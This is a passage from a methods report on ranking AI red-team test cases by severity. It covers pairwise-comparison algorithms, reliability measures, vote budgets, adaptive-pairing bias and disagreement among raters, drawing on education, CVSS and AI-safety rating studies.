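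The strict order was a harder test than most severity pools would be, since the best item had no easy opponents. Even so, the results suggest that 1,000 votes may not be enough to identify the single worst of 100 cases. Yan's (2022) thesis on the same problem, *Offline Evaluation via Human Preference Judgments*, considered further algorithms, including active ranking. Two algorithms stood out in the simulations, and Yan chose pruning for the experiment with people.

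In that experiment, crowdworkers compared answers to 50 search queries and gave 10,697 usable votes. The pools ranged from 5 to 130 answers, with a median of 15. Each set of ten pairs came with three test pairs with an obvious answer, and Yan and colleagues discarded the votes of anyone who got more than a quarter of the test pairs wrong.

Two rounds of voting on the final pairs agreed on at least one best answer for only 22 of the 50 queries. Some pools also turned out to contain exact copies of the winning answer, which deserve the same rank, but in the larger pools only 9 of 12 copies reached the top five. For a red team, these results suggest treating the output as a shortlist and reading a few cases beyond it.

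### Tests on text generators

Mohankumar and Khapra's results are more encouraging. They replayed human judgements on translation, summarising and similar tasks, and measured how many votes each of 13 algorithms needed to correctly identify the best of 7 to 28 systems in 95% of runs. The best algorithm, RMED, estimates how likely each system is to be the Condorcet winner and pairs a likely winner with the rival most likely to beat it. It needed 80% fewer votes on average than choosing pairs uniformly at random.

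The reduction in votes was largest in the largest pool. With 28 systems for paraphrasing, RMED needed 24,132 votes instead of 825,211. With 14 systems for translating Finnish, it needed 1,707 instead of 2,837. However, adaptive pairing did not always help. Interleaved Filtering, an early algorithm, needed more votes than uniform pairing on 12 of the 13 datasets, and Double Thompson Sampling needed more on three.

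These savings may not carry over to test cases. Mohankumar and Khapra compared systems, and a system can produce a fresh output for each vote. A test case is one fixed text, so each new vote on a pair needs a new rater. Their algorithms also identified only the best system, not a top 20 or a set of tiers.

The evidence on which algorithm to choose is also mixed. RUCB needed fewer votes than Double Thompson Sampling on 11 of Mohankumar and Khapra's 13 datasets. Wu and colleagues found that Double Thompson Sampling did better than RUCB when they started from 50 question-answering prompts and used a language model as judge. The performance of both algorithms depends on their settings, and the two studies measured success differently.

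Wu and colleagues also show that choosing pairs well cannot make up for a bad judge. On one geometry task, their judge picked the correct answer only 59% of the time when two prompts gave different answers. In a test with 20 prompts, the algorithm's leading prompt stayed around sixth to eighth place, whereas with a perfect judge the algorithm found the best prompt by the fourth round.

### Sorting around a threshold

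If a team only needs to know which cases are unacceptable, ordering them all first can take far more judgements than necessary. *Thresholding Bandit Problem with Both Duels and Pulls* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) studies algorithms that can use two kinds of query. A duel compares two items to find which is higher, and a pull evaluates one item directly. For severity, a pull would mean asking a judge whether a case is unacceptable.

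One approach is to rank all the items with duels, then use a few pulls to find where the threshold falls. In one simulated setting with 20 items, this took on the order of 100 million duels, which would cost about $36 million at 36 cents a vote. Half the items were bunched near the bottom of the scale and half near the top, so the ranking algorithms used nearly all their duels to separate items that were almost tied and far from the threshold.

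Their own algorithm, Rank-Search, alternates between duels and pulls. It uses duels to order the items roughly, then a binary search with pulls to find the threshold in that order. It labels every item clearly on one side and repeats the process on the rest with more duels per item. In the same setting, it needed far fewer duels than ranking all the items first. In this kind of pool, the number of pulls grows only with the square of the logarithm of the pool's size, while a method that uses only pulls has to ask about every item.

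Rank-Search's advantage shrinks when many items are close to the threshold. Xu and colleagues also tested it on separating harder from easier reading passages in a set of 491, with answers simulated from real difficulty grades. It still needed fewer pulls than the alternatives, but the difference was smaller, probably because many passages were in the two grades next to the boundary. A red team whose cases are mostly borderline should also expect a smaller advantage.

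### Batches, ties and settings

Textbook algorithms wait for each vote before choosing the next pair, so a red team with 20 raters would have 19 of them idle at any time. RUCB would tend to give all 20 the same pair until new votes arrived, whereas the random draws in Double Thompson Sampling would spread the raters over several pairs. Mohankumar and Khapra simulated delayed votes on one dataset and found that the best algorithms needed about the same number of votes as they did without the delay.

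Other methods already work in batches. For 100 cases, the first round of pruning has about 350 pairs, and raters can judge them all at once. Active ranking compares every remaining case once per round, and Quicksort can send out at once all 99 comparisons with the first case it chooses.

A team can also ask each rater to rank a small group of cases. *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025) simulated this for judging media bias. Ranking five texts yields ten pairwise results, but the study counts it as the same amount of work as judging one pair. That may be fair for a language model, but a person will take much longer to rank five test cases than to compare two.

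Ties are common when raters may declare them, though their share ranged from none to 52% across Mohankumar and Khapra's datasets. A tie usually counts as half a win for each side, which Busa-Fekete and colleagues note is equivalent on average to tossing a coin. Forcing a choice, as Yan and colleagues did, keeps the question simpler. Asking raters how much worse one case is may not help. In simulations with 10 and 20 items, *When Less Is More* (2025) found that counting plain wins and losses recovered the order better than counting graded answers.

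Whatever the answer format, an algorithm that must settle every pair can get stuck on two equally severe cases. In Yan and colleagues' simulations, Merge Double Thompson Sampling selected a single pair for up to 93 votes, and each vote would need a different rater. A cap of perhaps ten votes per pair prevents this but leaves some neighbouring cases in the ranking unordered.

Adaptive pairing also makes the votes harder to interpret. It can inflate the scale separation reliability. Because later votes go to different pairs from earlier ones, a change in the raters can also be mistaken for a change in the cases. Reserving some votes for randomly chosen pairs throughout the study gives the team a baseline for comparison.

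Finally, Mohankumar and Khapra had to tune two knockout algorithms by hand on earlier human judgements, because the algorithms' performance was very sensitive to their settings. Yan and colleagues adjusted the bandit algorithms in their simulations without success. A red team has no earlier judgements to tune on, but it can collect a few hundred votes on random pairs, fit a rough Bradley–Terry model, and simulate each algorithm on made-up pools with a similar spread of scores. If none of them clearly beats random pairing at the team's actual budget, random pairing is the safer choice.

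## How reliable such rankings have been in practice

Most evidence on the reliability of rankings from human votes comes from schools. In what education researchers call comparative judgement, examiners pick the better of two pieces of student work, and a Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, gathered the original votes from 101 such exercises, 77 of them from education and the rest on subjects as varied as cold-brew coffee and Brazilian cabinet posts. They measured the reliability of each set of scores in two ways.

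### Two measures

Split-half reliability is the correlation between scores from two separate halves of the raters. The team divides the raters into two groups at random, fits scores to each group's votes, and compares the results. If case i scores xi in one half and yi in the other, and the means are x̄ and ȳ, the correlation is

r = sum of (xi − x̄)(yi − ȳ) / √[sum of (xi − x̄)² × sum of (yi − ȳ)²]

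A value of 1 means the two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, and 0 means they are unrelated. A single split could give a high value by chance, so Kinnear and colleagues took the median of 100 random splits. Verhavert, De Maeyer and colleagues (2017) explain in *Scale Separation Reliability* that the split has to divide the raters, not the cases, because dividing the cases would break up the pairs that link them.

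Each half has only half the votes, so r understates the reliability of scores from all the raters. A common correction is the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r / (1 + r), which raises an r of 0.70 to 0.82. Its usual justification applies to tests made up of questions, but Kinnear and colleagues found that it worked reasonably well for votes too.

Scale separation reliability (SSR), the estimated share of the variance in scores that is not estimation error, needs no split:

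SSR = (SD² − MSE) / SD²

SD² is the variance of the fitted scores, and MSE is the average of their squared standard errors. In the four-case example with 20 votes per pair, the variance is 0.83 and the MSE is 0.054, so the SSR is 0.93.

The SSR is usually higher than split-half reliability. Across the 101 exercises, the median SSR was 0.91, compared with 0.79 for split-half reliability. Part of the difference comes from halving the votes. Differences between raters can also contribute, because the standard errors assume that all votes are independent. In the worst case, an exercise with nine novice raters had an SSR of 0.76 and a split-half reliability of 0.26.

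Verhavert and colleagues concluded from 27 earlier sets of scores that the SSR is a good stand-in for split-half reliability, but they counted differences of up to 0.3 as small. Kinnear and colleagues also accept it as a stand-in if researchers raise the usual threshold from 0.7 to 0.8. They based this on the 64 exercises that did not use adaptive pairing. In 32 of the 35 cases where half of the raters produced an SSR above 0.8, their scores correlated above 0.7 with those of the other half.

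Many of those 35 were well above 0.8, so a team that only just reaches the new pass mark should expect lower reliability. At an SSR of exactly 0.8, the line Kinnear and colleagues fitted to their data predicts a split-half reliability of 0.58, or 0.73 after the Spearman–Brown correction. They recommend reporting both measures when the material is new or hard to judge, as most red-team cases are.

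### What a reliability of 0.9 leaves unsettled

A ranking can have a reliability of 0.9 and still put almost half of all neighbouring pairs in the wrong order. In the pool of 100 cases spread evenly over 6 Bradley–Terry units, the true scores have a variance of 3.06. For a reliability of 0.9, the error variance has to be a ninth of that, or 0.34, which gives a standard error of 0.58. Neighbours are only 0.06 apart, so the typical error is nearly ten times the distance between them.

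The following table assumes that all scores have the same standard error and that the errors are independent and normally distributed:

| Reliability | Standard error of a score | Neighbouring pairs in the wrong order (of 99) | All pairs in the wrong order (of 4,950) | True ten worst that make the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.15 | 48 | 860 | 4.9 |
| 0.80 | 0.87 | 48 | 690 | 5.6 |
| 0.90 | 0.58 | 47 | 470 | 6.6 |
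| 0.99 | 0.18 | 40 | 135 | 8.8 |

In a pool of 100 items, a ranking with a reliability of 0.9 orders neighbouring pairs hardly better than guessing, which would get 49 or 50 of the 99 wrong. Across all 4,950 pairs, though, it gets more than 90% right. Most pairs are far apart, and those pairs determine the correlation. Getting 95% of neighbouring pairs right would require a reliability of about 0.9998. An exam board can therefore be satisfied with 1,000 votes, even though confirming the full order of the same pool takes hundreds of thousands.

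Reliability also depends on what else is in the pool. Suppose the team drops the milder 50 cases and keeps the same standard error of 0.58 for the rest. The variance of the true scores falls to 0.76, and the reliability falls from 0.90 to 0.69, although the team still knows just as much about each remaining case. A team can also raise the reliability by adding typing errors and other trivial failures to the pool, but this doesn't help it order the serious ones.

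A team that wants the ten worst cases should check how consistently its raters identify them. It can split the raters in half, rank the cases using each half's judgements, and count how many cases appear in both top tens. If the team wants severity tiers instead, it can count how many cases land in the same tier both times.

### How many votes per case

Published guidelines range from 10 to 41 votes per case, partly because researchers count votes differently. Kinnear and colleagues write that ten comparisons for every item are generally sufficient, meaning ten times as many votes as items. Each vote compares two items, so each item is in 20 votes. If each of n cases appears in v votes, the total is n × v / 2.

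The lowest estimates of how many votes each case needs come from a meta-analysis of 49 assessments by the Antwerp group that wrote *Scale Separation Reliability*. According to Kinnear and colleagues' summary, it took 10 to 14 votes to reach an SSR of 0.70 and 26 to 37 to reach 0.90. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma, 2022) gives the highest estimate, recommending at least 41 based on a simulation.

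| Aim | Votes that include each case | Total votes for 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| SSR of 0.70 (49 assessments) | 10–14 | 500–700 |
| SSR of 0.80 (64 non-adaptive exercises) | 20 | 1,000 |
| SSR of 0.90 (49 assessments) | 26–37 | 1,300–1,850 |
| Trustworthy estimate of reliability (simulation) | 41 | 2,050 |

The two sets of real data largely agree once their target reliabilities are taken into account, since 20 votes for 0.80 fits between the Antwerp ranges for 0.70 and 0.90. Crompvoets and colleagues studied how many votes it takes before the SSR can be trusted as an estimate of true reliability. They used a simulation, where the true scores are known, so they could compute true reliability as the squared correlation between true and estimated scores. A ranking from 15 votes per case may be reliable enough, but a team could not safely conclude this from its SSR.

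The figure of 41 votes per case is probably more than a varied pool of 100 test cases requires. It is for a pool of only 20 items with a true variance of 0.5, and larger and more varied pools generally needed fewer votes. It also lets the SSR fall up to 0.10 short of the true reliability. A margin of 0.05 requires 72 votes per case, and a margin of 0.03 requires 112. However, every simulated rater perceived the same true scores, and Crompvoets and colleagues warn that the SSR can overestimate reliability when raters do not.

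The number of votes explains little of the difference in reliability between real exercises. In the regressions by Kinnear and colleagues, votes per case accounted for 28% of the variation in SSR, and ten times as many votes went with an SSR only 0.07 higher. Much of the rest must come from what people were judging and who was judging it. Three exercises in which ordinary consumers compared coffees, ice creams and pizzas had SSRs below 0.8 despite more than 100 votes per item, perhaps because tastes differ.

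A red team can therefore estimate how many votes its own cases need from a pilot, but not from guidelines based on school essays. As long as the model fits and votes are independent, the average squared error is inversely proportional to the number of votes, so the ratio R / (1 − R), where R is the reliability, grows in proportion to that number. Suppose a pilot with 10 votes per case gives a reliability of 0.6, which is a ratio of 1.5. A reliability of 0.9 requires a ratio of 9, six times as high, so the team would need 60 votes per case. For 100 cases that is 3,000 votes in total, since each vote compares two cases. If the pilot gave a reliability of 0.8 instead, 23 votes per case would be enough.

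Kinnear and colleagues' guideline of 1,000 votes for 100 cases is also common practice. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, report that No More Marking, a platform that many British schools and researchers use, asks schools for the same ratio. If raters voted as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, 1,000 votes on random pairs from the evenly spaced pool would give a reliability of about 0.88. This is close to the 0.90 row of the table of errors, where six or seven of the true ten worst cases are ranked in the top ten.

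### Inflation from adaptive pairing

These guidelines all assume that the algorithm doesn't use earlier votes to choose pairs. When it does, the SSR can be badly wrong. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, simulated adaptive pairing and obtained SSR values above 0.8 from random data with no true order.

Suppose 100 cases are equally severe and every vote is a coin toss. With random pairs and 20 votes per case, chance alone gives the fitted scores a variance of about 0.2. The average squared error is also about 0.2, so the SSR is close to zero, as it should be.

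Now suppose the algorithm pairs cases with similar records. After four rounds, about six cases have won all four votes by luck, and about six have lost all four. The lucky cases are then paired with one another. They win only about half of these votes, but their scores stay high because their opponents also have high scores. The unlucky cases stay at the bottom for the same reason. Few votes compare the two groups, though such votes would reveal the mistake. The scores spread further apart while the calculated errors remain small. If the average squared error is still 0.2, an SSR of 0.8 requires the variance of the scores to be only 1.0.

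The effect also appears outside simulations. Two groups of experienced examiners compared the same 150 English essays, one group using adaptive pairs and the other random pairs, with about 14 votes per essay. *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* (Benton and Gallacher, 2018) gives the SSR as 0.97 for the adaptive exercise and 0.72 for the random one. Yet the scores from random pairs predicted the same students' results in other English assessments slightly better. The researchers who ran the two exercises also had examiners judge every pair in a subset of the essays, and used the results to lower the adaptive SSR from 0.97 to 0.84.

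*Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes two separate teams of judges who ranked the same International Baccalaureate essays using software that chose the pairs adaptively. The scale separation reliability (SSR) was 0.95, but the two teams' rankings correlated at only 0.64. The gap was much smaller in two studies of mathematics work with the same software, where the SSR was around 0.9 and separate teams' rankings correlated at 0.86 and 0.87.

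Repeating a whole study with new raters is the most convincing check, but it doubles the cost. A cheaper check is to draw random pairs from the whole pool, collect votes on them from the same kind of raters, and compare those votes with the predictions of a model fitted without them. For example, the fitted scores might predict that the higher-scoring case will win 85% of the votes on 200 random pairs, when it actually wins only 65%. The standard error is about three percentage points, so chance cannot explain the gap, and the model has exaggerated the differences in severity between cases.

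Even a perfect ranking doesn't predict every vote. In the evenly spaced pool, the truly worse case wins about 81% of votes on random pairs, because many pairs are close. A fitted model can also overstate the higher-scoring case's chance of winning by a few percentage points, even without adaptive pairing, because estimation error exaggerates some differences. If votes were coin tosses, the higher-scoring case would win about 50% of the held-out votes, whatever the SSR.

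A team can keep adaptive pairing if it widens the gap between paired items and sets a minimum number of voting rounds. Kimbell, who worked on the project that developed the method, reports that Rangel-Smith and Lynch adjusted the algorithm. The original software paired pieces of work about 0.67 units apart, where the better one wins about two votes in three. Rangel-Smith and Lynch recommended a gap of at least 1.5 units, where the better one wins 82% of votes, and at least 15 rounds before trusting the SSR, which means 750 votes for 100 cases. Bramley accepted this fix but asked whether adaptivity was still worthwhile, since random pairs are safe and only somewhat slower.

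Adaptive pairing may well not be worthwhile for a pool like the evenly spaced one. A vote between cases 1.5 units apart carries about 60% as much information as a vote between equals, and a random pair from that pool averages 51%, so adaptive pairing reduces the number of votes needed only modestly. The reduction is larger for the most severe case, for which a random opponent gives only 33%, and in pools with a wider range of severity. A red team interested only in its worst cases therefore has more reason to pair adaptively than an exam board, which has to grade everyone.

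Hamilton and Tawn partly blame how researchers fit the scores. They simulated 100 items with 20 votes each, pairing items either at random or in a tournament that matches those with similar records. They then tried four of the penalties that keep scores finite. All four worked well with random pairs, but only one did with the tournament.

The most common penalty adjusts a case's wins by 0.3 × (1 − 2 × the share of votes it won). A severe case that wins 18 of 20 votes against random opponents loses 0.24 of a win, which pulls its score towards the middle. In a tournament, the same case is paired with other severe cases and might win only 12 votes, so it loses just 0.06 of a win and its score stays too high. The penalty that worked replaces the share of votes won with the case's average predicted win probability against the whole pool, which doesn't depend on which opponents it faced. Hamilton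 and Tawn also propose a correction based on simulating new votes from the fitted model, which removed most of the bias whichever penalty they started with.

### Comparing or rating

None of this shows that comparisons are better than ratings. The best-known direct test used best-worst scaling, a variant in which raters see several items, usually four, and pick the two extremes. For severity, these would be the most and least severe cases.

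If a rater picks A as the most severe of four cases and D as the least, then A is worse than B, C and D, and both B and C are worse than D. This one answer settles five of the six possible pairs, leaving only the order of B and C unknown. It carries less information than five separate votes because some of the five results follow from others. There are 12 possible answers, so with perfect raters one answer carries at most log₂(12), or about 3.6, times as much information as a single vote. A simple score for a case is the share of its appearances in which raters called it the most severe, minus the share in which they called it the least severe.

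In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) compared best-worst scaling with ratings on a nine-point scale. Crowdworkers judged how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were, giving about 64,000 answers by each method. Split-half reliability was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings, and the gap was larger with fewer answers. Best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with three answers per term in each half of the data, while ratings needed ten.

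The difference was greatest for phrases that take some thought. For positive phrases with a negation, such as "nothing wrong", reliability was 0.79 with best-worst scaling and 0.17 with ratings. Both figures are lower than for the whole list, partly because these phrases cover a narrow range, which lowers any correlation. The range was equally narrow for both methods, but reliability dropped much further with ratings. This is encouraging for red teams, whose hardest decisions are also among cases of similar severity.

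Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared best-worst scaling with rating scales at equal numbers of answers, but did not account for mental effort. A best-worst answer requires reading four items, while a rating requires reading one. At a reliability of 0.95, three best-worst answers per term require 12 readings, against ten for ratings. This difference hardly matters for single words, which take almost no time to read. But if test cases run to several hundred words, reading could be most of the work, and the advantage of best-worst scaling might disappear.

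Best-worst scaling has also worked on material much closer to red teaming. For *Ruddit* (2021), Hada, Sudhir and colleagues had 725 crowdworkers judge the offensiveness of 6,000 Reddit comments. Each comment appeared in eight different groups of four, and six people judged each group. The 95,255 answers gave a split-half reliability of 0.88, or 0.86 if computed from ranks instead of scores. The raters had only a broad definition of offensive language and an instruction to follow their instincts.

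A reliability of 0.88 is good for such a contentious subject, though Hada and colleagues aimed to collect extra offensive and emotional comments, which may have widened the range and raised the correlation. They did not collect ratings of the same comments, so the figure doesn't show that comparing was the better choice. The design also takes a lot of work. For 100 test cases, it would need 200 groups of four and 1,200 answers, and each rater would have to read four cases before answering.

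Ratings did better in Benton and Gallacher's study of essays. Besides the two comparison exercises, they had marks for all 150 essays from each of 17 examiners. They judged each method by how well its scores predicted the students' results in other English assessments, which avoids relying on an inflated SSR. Comparison scores predicted those results better than one examiner's marks, but only about as well as the average of two examiners' marks.

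Examiners took 3.5 minutes to compare two essays and about seven to mark one, so comparison was about four times as fast per essay. But each essay needed more than 13 comparisons, and its share of that time came to over 20 minutes, compared with 14 minutes for marking it twice. Software timed the comparisons, but the marking time is a rough estimate from a questionnaire, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

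Benton and Gallacher then tested whether seeing two essays side by side improves judgement. For every pair in the random comparison exercise, they replaced the examiner's vote with an artificial vote for whichever essay a given marker had awarded more marks. Scores from the artificial votes predicted the students' other results about as well as scores from the real votes. They argue that the benefit of comparative judgement comes from combining many judgements of each essay in a statistical model, which a team can also do with ratings.

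Some examiners are harsher than others, and some use more of the scale. Subtracting each examiner's average mark and dividing by the standard deviation of their marks removes both differences, provided that everyone marks a similar mix of essays. Comparisons don't need this adjustment because a harsh examiner is harsh on both essays. Adjusting single marks this way eliminated almost half of the advantage that random comparisons had over them.

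The 17 examiners had never marked that exam paper before, but they worked from a marking scheme, which people who rate AI failures for severity seldom have. Without a shared scale, severity ratings may be less consistent than the marks in the essay study, but they would be quicker to give. The examiners who compared essays got through about 300 words a minute, close to ordinary reading speed, so a quick rating of a 500-word case might take under two minutes. A team could collect 20 quick ratings of each of 100 such cases in about 58 hours, the same reading time as 1,000 pairwise votes on them.

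The length of the cases is therefore a sensible guide to which method to use. If cases are short, as single prompts and replies often are, comparisons add little reading, and the team doesn't have to define a scale. If they are long, such as the record of an AI agent's work over several hours, a few adjusted ratings per case may be a better use of the raters' time. The team can choose between the methods by running a pilot with 30 or 40 cases. Two groups of raters work on the same cases for the same number of hours, one comparing and one rating, and the team then computes the split-half reliability of each group's scores.

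## Raters who contradict themselves or one another

A low split-half reliability shows that two halves of the raters ranked the cases differently, but not why. Votes can mislead a team in four ways, and each needs a different remedy:

| Problem | How to recognise it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips | A rater answers differently when the same pair comes back | More votes |
| Careless or reversed raters | A rater gets obvious pairs wrong | Screening |
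| Lasting disagreement | Raters repeat their own answers but differ from one another | A decision about whose view counts |
| Shared bias | Raters agree, but facts or experts contradict them | A better question or different raters |

Extra votes don't resolve lasting disagreement or correct shared bias. If 60% of people think a leaked home address is worse than a fake invoice, 10,000 votes will give a very precise estimate of that 60%, but the other 40% will still disagree. If the raters all make the same mistake, the ranking will be wrong but still appear highly reliable.

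### The cost of flipped votes

Suppose slips flip a share e of all votes. A case that would have won a share p of them keeps 1 − e of those and gains a share e of its opponent's. Its win probability becomes

p × (1 − e) + (1 − p) × e

With p written as 0.5 + g, where g is the gap, this simplifies to 0.5 + (1 − 2e) × g. The gap therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e. Since the number of votes needed grows with 1/gap², it rises by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e)². For a pair with a gap of 0.10, the Hoeffding bound at 95% confidence gives:

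| Votes flipped | Remaining gap | Votes needed | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 150 | – |
| 10% | 0.08 | 234 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 0.06 | 416 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 0.04 | 936 | 6.3 times |

A rater who clicks at random is right half the time, so one such rater in ten flips 5% of all votes and raises the number of judgements needed by 23%. A rater who misread the question and always picks the milder case flips every vote they cast, and one such rater in ten raises the number needed by 56%. Reversed raters do more damage than careless ones but are easier to correct for, because the team can reverse their answers.

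When a team estimates gaps from a pilot, slips have already shrunk those gaps, so applying this factor would count the slips twice. The formula assumes that slips are equally common on every pair, but they are probably more common on close pairs, which already need the most votes.

### Many votes from few raters

Votes from the same rater partly repeat one opinion. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, the factor by which such repetition inflates the variance of an estimate. If each rater casts m votes and any two votes by the same rater have a correlation of ρ, the design effect is

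1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Suppose 20 raters each cast 50 votes on pairs containing one privacy failure and one fraud, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 5.9, so these 1,000 votes estimate how people weigh privacy against fraud about as precisely as 169 votes from 169 different people. Doubling the votes per rater raises this effective sample size only to 183, and it can't exceed 20/0.1, or 200, however many votes these 20 people cast. Spreading the original 1,000 votes over 100 raters raises it to 526.

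Ratings in real studies can be far more concentrated among a few annotators than this. Ford and colleagues collected 47,408 harm ratings from 17 annotators in their first round, nearly 2,800 each, and 34,848 from 12 in their second. Their statistical model includes a term for each annotator's general harshness, which corrects for somebody who rates everything high but not for somebody who is harsh only about disinformation. Pairwise comparisons cancel general harshness without any model, so the main remaining concern is annotators' views about particular kinds of harm.

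### Twelve experts and 66 vulnerability types

The NIST study of the CVSS formula shows how much even specialists disagree. In *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022) asked 12 members of the group that maintains CVSS to order 66 types of vulnerability, which covered 90% of the flaws in the National Vulnerability Database, using their own opinions rather than the existing scores. Software placed each type by binary insertion, and experts could call two types equal. On average, each expert made 216 judgements, rather than the 2,145 needed to compare every pair. This took an average of 3.5 hours, or about a minute per judgement.

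Mell and colleagues then compared the finished orders two at a time. On average, two experts disagreed about 22.5% of pairs, including pairs that only one of them called equal, and gave opposite answers on 14.4%. If the experts all shared one underlying order and differed only through independent slips, each would have been wrong on about 8% of pairs, since 2 × 0.08 × 0.92 is close to 14.4%. The experts maintain the standard and were comparing tidy descriptions made of eight fixed attributes, so ordinary raters reading messy test cases would probably conflict more.

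One expert's order initially disagreed with the others on 82.1% of pairs and was the opposite of theirs on 73.8%. The types at the bottom of this order included a flaw that attackers can exploit over the internet, without a password or any help from a victim, to cause a total loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The expert had answered everything backwards. Mell and colleagues reversed the answers and checked this with the expert, which reduced the disagreement to 25.8%. By the formula above, leaving one reversed rater among 12 would have increased the number of votes needed by 44%.

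Another expert finished in 43 minutes and disagreed with the others on 35.2% of pairs. This expert offered to redo the task more carefully, took 48 minutes, and still disagreed with the others on 32.7%. The second order contradicted the first on 27.9% of pairs and reversed it on 13.3%. This expert agreed with their own earlier answers less than two typical experts agreed with each other.

The 27.9% comes from only one person, who repeated the task because the first attempt looked odd. Sorting can also turn one wrong answer into several misordered pairs, so the share of wrong answers may have been much smaller. Mell and colleagues merged the 12 orders by voting, discarding some judgements that would have formed cycles. Their main measurements hardly depended on which attempt they used, changing by at most 0.04 points between the first, the second and a combination of the two.

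### The same flaws nine months later

A larger study measured how often people change their severity ratings of the same case. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023), 196 CVSS users scored software flaws. Nine months later, 59 of them scored two of the same flaws again, and 68% of those 59 put at least one flaw in a different severity band. Of the 118 repeat scores, 51 (43%) changed band.

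The changes look like noise, since 27 of the 51 were increases and 24 were decreases. About 68% of participants changed at least one of their two repeat scores, as expected if every repeat score had the same independent chance of changing. Screening would have done little here because the changes were not concentrated in a few careless participants.

A typical pool might produce fewer changes, because Wunder and colleagues chose flaws that experts already argued about. A different answer on a single attribute can push a score into another band. Years of experience with CVSS had no measurable effect on how well people scored. Consulting the documentation during the assessment helped, though about 30% of participants had never read it.

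Some of the conflict came from unclear rules. According to the documentation, a victim who merely visits an infected web page has interacted with the attack, but only 58% of participants agreed. On another attribute, one participant remarked that asking ten people gets you "10 coin tosses". It is hard to tell from the votes alone whether raters are interpreting unclear rules differently or hold different values. A team should therefore ask a few raters to explain their answers before it concludes that they disagree about severity, since clarifying a question costs less than collecting thousands of extra votes.

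### Estimating each rater's accuracy

Obvious test pairs, like those Yan and colleagues gave their crowdworkers, catch both careless and reversed raters, whereas repeated pairs miss reversed raters because they answer backwards both times. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, checked people who judged chatbot conversations for three other warning signs: unusually frequent disagreement with other raters, long runs of the same answer, and very short or very long completion times. They inspected the suspicious raters' answers by hand and removed 31 people. The inspection matters because a careful rater with an unpopular opinion will also disagree with the others unusually often.

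Instead of removing raters, a statistical model can give their votes less weight. Plain Bradley–Terry treats all raters alike. Crowd-BT, a 2013 extension described in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019), gives each rater an accuracy η between 0 and 1. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) interprets it as the probability that the rater agrees with the true preference. The chance that a rater calls case i worse than case j is

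η × p(i over j) + (1 − η) × p(j over i)

This is the formula for flipped votes, with a separate error rate of 1 − η for each rater, where η is the rater's accuracy. If η is 0.5, the rater's votes are coin tosses and have no effect on the severity scores. If η is near zero, the model reverses the votes, as Mell and colleagues did by hand. Fitting the model estimates the accuracies and severity scores together by finding the values that best explain all the votes. On close pairs, a vote's weight is roughly proportional to (2η − 1)², so one vote from a rater with an accuracy of 0.9 carries as much weight as 16 from a rater with an accuracy of 0.6.

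Accuracy describes an honest rater only crudely, because a rater with an η of 0.9 would be wrong almost 10% of the time even when comparing a death with a typing error. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) tests later models that give each rater a precision, which in the Bradley–Terry version multiplies the difference between two severity scores. Raters with low precision are unsure about close pairs but still get the obvious ones right. Another later model, in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), estimates rater quality with Bayesian methods, which combine the votes with a starting assumption about raters so that nobody gets an extreme weight from only a few votes.

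All of these models rely on the votes alone, with no independent measure of the truth. Crowd-BT would predict exactly the same votes if every score changed sign and every η became 1 − η, so the analyst has to assume that most raters are better than chance. Under that assumption, raters count as accurate when they agree with the prevailing view.

Weighting raters by their estimated accuracy is a serious problem when a minority sees a harm that others miss. Suppose 30% of raters recognise a coded threat against their ethnic group, and the other 70% take it for nonsense. If many pairs in the pool involve such threats, the model will give the 30% low accuracy estimates and discount their votes on all pairs, including those about fraud and self-harm. If their estimated accuracy falls below 0.5, the model will even treat their votes that the threats are severe as evidence that they are mild. If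 such pairs are rare, these raters keep their weight, though the others still outvote them on the threats.

### Groups that see different harms

Studies of AI safety judgements have found cases where different groups of raters disagree. Homan and colleagues analysed data from DICES, a public set of 1,340 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot. Between 60 and 104 raters judged each conversation. In one conversation, the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully offers to wait. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called the conversation unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. Homan and colleagues chose it as an illustration, so the difference is probably larger than usual.

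Average differences between groups are much smaller. For *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), Rastogi, Teh and colleagues recruited 637 raters from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity to judge 1,000 AI-generated images, each paired with an adversarial prompt. When raters were asked how harmful they personally found an image, the probability that a Black rater gave a higher score than a White rater was 0.57, where 0.50 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.55 for women compared with men, and 0.503 for the youngest raters compared with the oldest. When raters were asked how harmful others would find the image, the first two figures fell to 0.53 and 0.52.

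But a small average difference can hide large differences on individual cases. Rastogi and colleagues repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, then looked for images that only the group's average marked as unsafe. Of the 450 images chosen for bias, the South Asian, Latinx and Black groups each flagged 24 to 28 that the other raters would usually have passed. A severity ranking based on the whole pool would tend to put these images too low for the people they affect. Overall agreement was only 0.24, where 1 is perfect, although Rastogi and colleagues had deliberately favoured images that earlier annotators disagreed about.

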